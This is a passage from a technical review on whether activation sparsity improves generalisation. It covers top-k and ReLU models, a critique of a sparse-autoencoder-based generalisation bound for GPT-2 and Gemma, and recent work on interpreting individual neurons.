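The results with random labels come closest to showing an effect on generalisation, because those models learned from partly wrong labels and predicted correct ones on new images. With 80 per cent random labels, the standard model began to overfit after about 45,000 steps, when its test accuracy fell while its training accuracy kept rising. The top-128 model kept improving until the end of training. Stopping the standard model early would probably have recovered some of the 5.45-point difference.

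The standard ViT was probably sparse too. If it was about as sparse as the ViT in the previous section, which was trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, the experiment compares a model averaging roughly 194 active units with one that has at most 128. It shows the effect of making a sparse model somewhat sparser and more uniform, but doesn't show how a model with half of its units active would have performed.

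Tighter limits on the number of active units eventually reduce accuracy. ViT lost about 0.3 per cent on ImageNet-21k with 256 active units, and a T5 model with 3 billion parameters lost about the same amount with 128.

### Alternating between dense and sparse activity

In *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes*, Wang (2026) reported a gain on clean data for a 28-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs without data augmentation, dropout or weight decay. At first the network kept all its activations. After every epoch, the share it could keep fell by either 1 percentage point or 2 per cent of its current value. When training accuracy dropped too far, the limit returned to 100 per cent and the cycle restarted.

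The best test accuracy was 86.9 per cent for the baseline, 87.97 per cent for the first schedule and 88.02 per cent for the second. Wang ran each version once and reported its best epoch, which favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates more. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.3 points. The schedules' lead of about 1.1 points over the baseline is suggestive, but repeated runs could change it.

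Accuracy was highest after the limit had returned to a fairly high level, not while the network was at its sparsest. Wang concludes that greater sparsity doesn't directly improve generalisation and suggests that the alternation may help. The baseline had almost no other protection against overfitting, so dropout or weight decay might have produced the same gain.

Penalising activations has also slightly improved the accuracy of image classifiers. *Dual sparse training framework* (2024) reports accuracy gains of 0.28 per cent for ResNet18 and 0.5 per cent for ResNet50, with activation sparsity up by 27.5 and 24.2 per cent respectively. This kind of penalty sets some activations to zero and shrinks the rest, and either effect could explain the gains.

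### Language models with ReLU and top-k activations

The simplest way to make a language model sparser is to use ReLU instead of a smoother activation function. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) compared ReLU, SiLU and GELU in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. All three performed very similarly, although ReLU sometimes needed slightly longer training to catch up. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) also compared models with 1.3 billion parameters, controlling for parameter count and training data, and found plain ReLU consistently worse than SwiGLU. Squared ReLU and ReGLU, a gated unit with a ReLU gate, came very close to SwiGLU by 100 billion tokens. Both produce exact zeros, so sparsity doesn't have to reduce quality, but neither paper found that sparsity improved quality.

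In *Sparsing Law* (2024), more training data made ReLU models sparser and SiLU models denser, yet their training loss and task performance remained comparable. If sparsity were a major cause of good performance, the ReLU models should have outperformed the SiLU models.

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* adds a penalty on the size of the activations and varies its strength in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 hidden units per layer. Without the penalty, an average of 911 units per layer, or 16 per cent, were active. Moderate penalties reduced this more than tenfold with essentially no drop in performance on seven benchmarks, and cross-entropy loss stayed within 2 per cent of the unpenalised model's. Performance began to fall when fewer than about 28 units per layer, or 0.5 per cent, were active. The strongest penalty left an average of less than one active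 unit per layer, though a few tokens still activated several hundred.

The table gives the results at the recommended penalty for models of different sizes.

| Parameters | Benchmark accuracy, baseline | Benchmark accuracy, sparse | Speed when running | Speed when training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
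| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

These gains are in speed only. A gain in generalisation would also be hard to detect here, because the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter from a very large collection of web text. Training this way repeats little data, so there is little overfitting for sparsity to prevent.

Even the gain in speed depends on specialised software and the size of the layer. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) found that, without custom code, a top-k layer was slower than a dense one on a GPU for inputs of up to 1,024 dimensions, because picking the largest values took longer than the skipped multiplications would have.

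Models appear to adapt less easily to abrupt changes in their activations than to gradual ones. *TopK Language Models* (2025) had good results from starting training with fully dense layers and slowly shrinking the outputs outside the top k to zero. It left the last few layers dense to preserve what the model could express.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained transformers with their three changes and got mixed results. In T5, the share of active units on test data fell from 29.9 to 19.9 per cent, and the loss was 4.61, against 4.59 after ordinary fine-tuning. ViT became both less accurate and less sparse. Its accuracy fell from 77.35 to 74.46 per cent, against 77.17 after ordinary fine-tuning, and its share of active units rose from 8.7 to 10.2 per cent.

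### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would vary k while keeping the width, data, initial weights and order of the examples the same. It would include models both denser and sparser than ReLU training normally produces, since most of the baselines above were already sparse. Each model would need its own weight decay and stopping time, tuned on validation data. Otherwise, the sparsity limit might improve results only by supplying regularisation that the baseline lacks. Several runs per setting would show whether differences of a percentage point are real.

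Limiting k can make the training data harder to fit, which narrows the generalisation gap without reducing the error on new data. Comparing models at equal training loss avoids this problem, but the sparse model may then need more training steps. Researchers would therefore have to report results both at equal loss and at equal numbers of steps.

Two further controls would separate activation sparsity from related properties. A layer with only k units in total would test whether it matters that different inputs use different units. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, would test whether it matters which units are off.

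Repeating the experiment with different numbers of training examples would connect it to the theory. If sparsity reduces sample complexity, the sparse model should reach any given test error with fewer examples, even when the labels are clean. If sparsity only limits memorisation of wrong labels, its advantage should disappear as the labels improve, as it did for the top-128 ViT.

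## Generalisation bounds from sparse autoencoder features

Counting active units can miss sparsity in a layer whose activation vector has no entries near zero but is the sum of a few vectors from a large collection. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses this kind of sparsity to bound the error of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. The bound is valid under its assumptions, but it certifies a model that has already been trained, and sparsity contributes little to the bound.

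### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the topic of a text or a word's part of speech. The superposition hypothesis states that networks represent more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature its own direction fⱼ in the space of activations. An activation vector is then

x = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ

where most of the strengths aⱼ are zero on any one input. Because there are more features than dimensions, their directions must overlap.

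Suppose two neurons represent three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the third feature is present, with strength 1, the activation vector is (−0.5, −0.87) and both neurons are active. The vector's inner products with the three directions are −0.5, −0.5 and 1, so a ReLU layer with these directions as its weights outputs (0, 0, 1), a sparse description of the dense activations in terms of features.

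This works only if few features are present at once. When the first two appear together, the ReLU layer outputs 0.5 for each instead of 1. When all three appear with equal strength, they cancel, and the activation vector is zero.

Random directions overlap less in higher dimensions. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.02, and 64 active features together shift the reading of another feature by about 0.17.

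Each neuron in the example is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a layer can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. If two neurons represent two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are orthogonal.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the features from a model's activations. Its encoder turns x into s numbers, called latents, where s is much larger than the input dimension n. The decoder multiplies each latent zⱼ by a learned direction and adds the results, plus a bias, to give a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the average of

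‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

As in classical sparse coding, the second term favours codes with few active latents. Some versions instead keep only the k largest latents.

### A bound from pools of features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal take a trained language model and a trained sparse autoencoder and fix both. They run the autoencoder on a calibration set of text and collect every feature that appears at least once. If this pool has P features and the dictionary has s (their m), the Sparse Semantic Dimension is

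SSD = P log(es/P)

The logarithm is natural, with base e. P is the number of features used anywhere in the calibration text, and k is the number used on a single token.

For any pool G of P features, let h_G be the language model with one layer's activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction from only the k strongest features in G. Bounding the original model's error takes four steps.

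1. For a single fixed predictor with loss between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its expected loss exceeds its average on m independent test sequences by more than t. That chance is at most exp(−2mt²/B²).
2. The dictionary contains C(s, P) possible pools of size P, which is at most (es/P)^P. Making the guarantee hold for all of them at once adds the logarithm of that number, the SSD, to the logarithm of 1/δ.
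3. On a share η of inputs, the autoencoder would use a feature outside the pool. Each such input can change the loss by at most B, so this adds ηB.
4. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction changes the loss by an average of ε̂ on the test sequences, and a second use of Hoeffding's inequality covers the difference between this average and its expected value.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the original model's expected loss is therefore at most

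test loss of h_G + ε̂ + ηB + B√((SSD + log(2/δ)) / (2m)) + B√(log(4/δ) / (2m))

The loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each token. It has no upper limit if a model can give the correct token a probability near zero, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's prediction in equal parts with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. This caps the loss at B = log₂(2V) for a vocabulary of V tokens, or about 19 bits for Gemma-2B and 16.6 for GPT-2 Small.

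### The bound for two language models

The experiments used autoencoders with 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small and 16,384 for Gemma-2B, with at most 64 features active per token. The calibration set had 6,250 sequences of 32 tokens, and the test set had 70,000. The table lists the bound's terms in bits per token, with δ = 0.05.

| Term | GPT-2, English | Gemma, English | Gemma, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
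| Test loss with the pool | 7.35 | 6.39 | 18.78 |
| Reconstruction gap ε̂ | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Features outside the pool, ηB | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.67 |
| Complexity term with SSD | 6.96 | 6.49 | 6.48 |
| Last term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bound | 14.86 | 13.60 | 27.17 |
| Uniform guess | 15.62 | 17.97 | 17.97 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a bound non-vacuous if it is below the loss of a uniform guess. On English text, the bound first falls below that loss at about 28,000 test sequences for Gemma and 55,000 for GPT-2. It is still loose, because the bound of 13.60 bits corresponds to a uniform guess among about 12,000 tokens, while the measured loss of 6.39 bits corresponds to about 84.

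With only 1,000 calibration sequences, Gemma's bound rose to 15.42 bits and GPT-2's to 20.11, which is vacuous. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conclude that larger models learn "sharper" features that need less data to identify. Two models are weak evidence for a scaling law, particularly as the smaller model's autoencoder has the larger dictionary.

### Pools that contain almost the whole dictionary

The pool includes 15,985 of Gemma's 16,384 features (98 per cent) and 24,390 of GPT-2's 24,576 (99 per cent). The SSD rises with P and reaches its maximum, s, when the pool is the whole dictionary. Gemma's SSD is 16,379 out of a possible 16,384, so restricting the features to a pool barely lowers it.

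Halving Gemma's complexity term would require a pool of about 1,100 features, and a pool that much smaller would fit the data badly. GPT-2's pool from the smaller calibration set lacked only 278 of the features in the pool from the larger set, but the share of inputs needing a feature outside the pool rose from 1.2 to 32.9 per cent. That increase alone added 5.3 bits to the bound.

The number of features active on each token, k, affects the formula only by requiring P to be at least k. If all 16,384 features were active on every token, P would equal s and the SSD would be 16,384, practically the same as with 64 active. The SSD therefore measures how much of the dictionary a dataset uses rather than activation sparsity.

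The formula also overstates the number of possible pools. Choosing 15,985 features is the same as choosing which 399 to leave out, so the exact logarithm of C(s, P) is about 1,870, whereas the formula gives 16,379. As in the routing bound by Zhao and colleagues, the approximation adds the most to the bound when every feature is selected, although the exact logarithm is then zero. The exact logarithm falls as the pool grows beyond half of the dictionary.

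Even with the exact count, the bound includes a penalty for a choice that the experiment didn't make on the test data. The calibration text had already fixed the pool, so only one predictor was being tested and step 2 was unnecessary. The next table applies these corrections to Gemma's results on English. The last row uses the model's own loss, which can be at most 7.01 bits given the reported gaps.

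| Calculation | Complexity term | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 6.49 | 13.60 |
| Exact number of pools | 2.20 | 9.3 |
| Pool fixed before testing | 0.10 | 7.2 |
| Hoeffding's inequality on the model itself | 0.09 | At most 7.1 |

### A certificate for a finished model

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model gives a tighter bound. They prefer theirs because it divides the guarantee into interpretable parts and links generalisation to the model's internal representations. For the terms they report, that link is weak. The complexity term is almost the same for English and random tokens. They write that a lower SSD on new data certifies robust generalisation, but the SSD is slightly lower for random tokens (about 16,330) than for English, even though no model could predict random tokens.

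The bound doesn't include training error, so it can't explain the difference between training error and error on new data. The paper nevertheless presents it as a solution to the puzzle of why language models with billions of weights generalise. A model that had memorised its training set could have the same complexity term and a higher test loss. Bounds that count weights are large because they allow for the many networks that training could have produced. A bound doesn't need this allowance when the weights are fixed and the test data are fresh, however many weights the model has and however dense its activations are.

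Learning the autoencoder adds no term to the bound, for the same reason. Mehta and Gray's bound for sparse coding includes a term of order √(ns/m) for learning the dictionary. GPT-2's dictionary has ns = 768 × 24,576, or about 19 million, entries. With m = 70,000 examples, that term would be about 16, before logarithms, while the loss cannot exceed 1.

Explaining generalisation would require a bound that starts from the training loss and adds a penalty for what the model learned. Lotfi and colleagues derived such a bound in 2024 by compressing the weights of language models. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal took their smoothed loss from that work, but they object that the compression substantially degrades the models. Leaving the model unchanged avoids this degradation, but the resulting bound doesn't explain how the model generalises from its training data.

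### Feature counts on unfamiliar inputs

The approach has a practical use that doesn't depend on the bound. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal counted all the nonzero latents for each input, without the limit of 64, to test whether unusual text activates more of them.

| Input | GPT-2, mean | GPT-2, maximum | Gemma, mean | Gemma, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.0 | 165 | 60.3 | 237 |
| Program code | 60.0 | 203 | 64.3 | 382 |
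| Random tokens | 78.9 | 419 | 78.3 | 3,840 |

Unfamiliar inputs activate more features on average, but the shift for code is less than half a standard deviation in both models, so the count would often fail to distinguish code from English. For random tokens, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest raising an alarm when more than 500 features are active. No GPT-2 count reached that level. Gemma's counts on random tokens have a mean of 78 and a standard deviation of 94, so at most about 5 per cent of them can exceed 500, and the alarm would miss the rest.

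The bound rises on random tokens, from 13.60 to 27.17 bits for Gemma, but 12.4 of the extra 13.6 bits come from the test loss. The test loss alone would therefore show that the model was failing.

### Whether the sparsity belongs to the model

An autoencoder that keeps only 64 latents active produces a sparse code for any input, including noise, so the code's sparsity is not evidence about the model. An argument about generalisation has to rest on how well the code reconstructs the activations and whether the model uses its features.

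Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested this by shuffling the latents before decoding, which left the number and sizes of the active ones unchanged. The reconstruction gap rose to about 6.5 bits for GPT-2 and 8.5 for Gemma, so sparsity alone isn't enough and the particular directions matter. But the decoder was trained on the original order, so any autoencoder that reconstructs well would probably fail the same way, whether or not its directions matched the model's features.

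A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, which keeps exactly k latents for each input, recovered 43 per cent. It recovered 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common, so the failure depends on both the method and the data.

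Korznikov and colleagues used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B to compare fully trained autoencoders with versions that kept some parts random or nearly random. The partly random versions scored 0.79 for reconstruction, against 0.85 for the fully trained ones, 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. In one version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This leaves up to 36 per cent of its squared length free to adapt, so calling this version "random" understates how much it learned. The results do suggest that an autoencoder with largely arbitrary directions could have a certificate only a little worse than Gemma's.

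Sparse codes can also come from the text itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the latents were about as easy to describe as those from trained models, and reconstruction was similar. Individual words are rare in text, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. But in later layers, latents from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from random models still responded to only one or a few. *SAEBench* (2025) also found that autoencoders on a trained Pythia model scored higher than those on a random one on most measures, especially at isolating known concepts in a few latents. Training therefore changes which features a sparse code contains, even where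 the code was already sparse before training.

Some of what a model represents isn't sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They removed the directions of these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on the remainder. It had far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing an equal number of sparser latents did not have this effect, so the density comes from the model's activations and not from a fault in the autoencoder's training.

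Many of these dense latents come in pairs with opposite directions. An autoencoder's latents can't be negative, so it needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs track a token's position in the text, and others affect how confident the model's next prediction is. Both kinds of information are relevant to almost every token. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and some of the others may be mixtures of sparse features.

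A direction may not always stand for the same thing. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Counting active directions would record one feature in all four cases.

### The case for individual neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal give a similar reason for building their bound on autoencoder features. Work from 2026 has challenged this view.

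In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped find the original example, in which an image model's car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. That explanation required a later neuron to read the combination back out, but on re-examination none did. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These estimates treat a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and depend on what qualifies as one job. Many neurons that seemed to mix jobs had extended an earlier one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

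A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated kinds of question, those about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and those about the fourth Gospel, whose author is called John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that steering a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

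These findings do not show how sparse the neurons are, because a neuron can have one clear function and still be active on most inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that feed-forward neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neurons' outputs to zero on each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent.

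That figure excludes a shared expert that runs on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that when the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12 per cent if all neurons are ranked together. Some of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when tokens were grouped by a standard clustering method instead of the router.

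The group then measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The share needed per token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If these neurons formed a single layer that met the conditions of Li and colleagues' theorem, then at a fixed number of examples the sparse complexity √(sk/m) would rise about 27-fold and the dense complexity s/√m would rise 36-fold.
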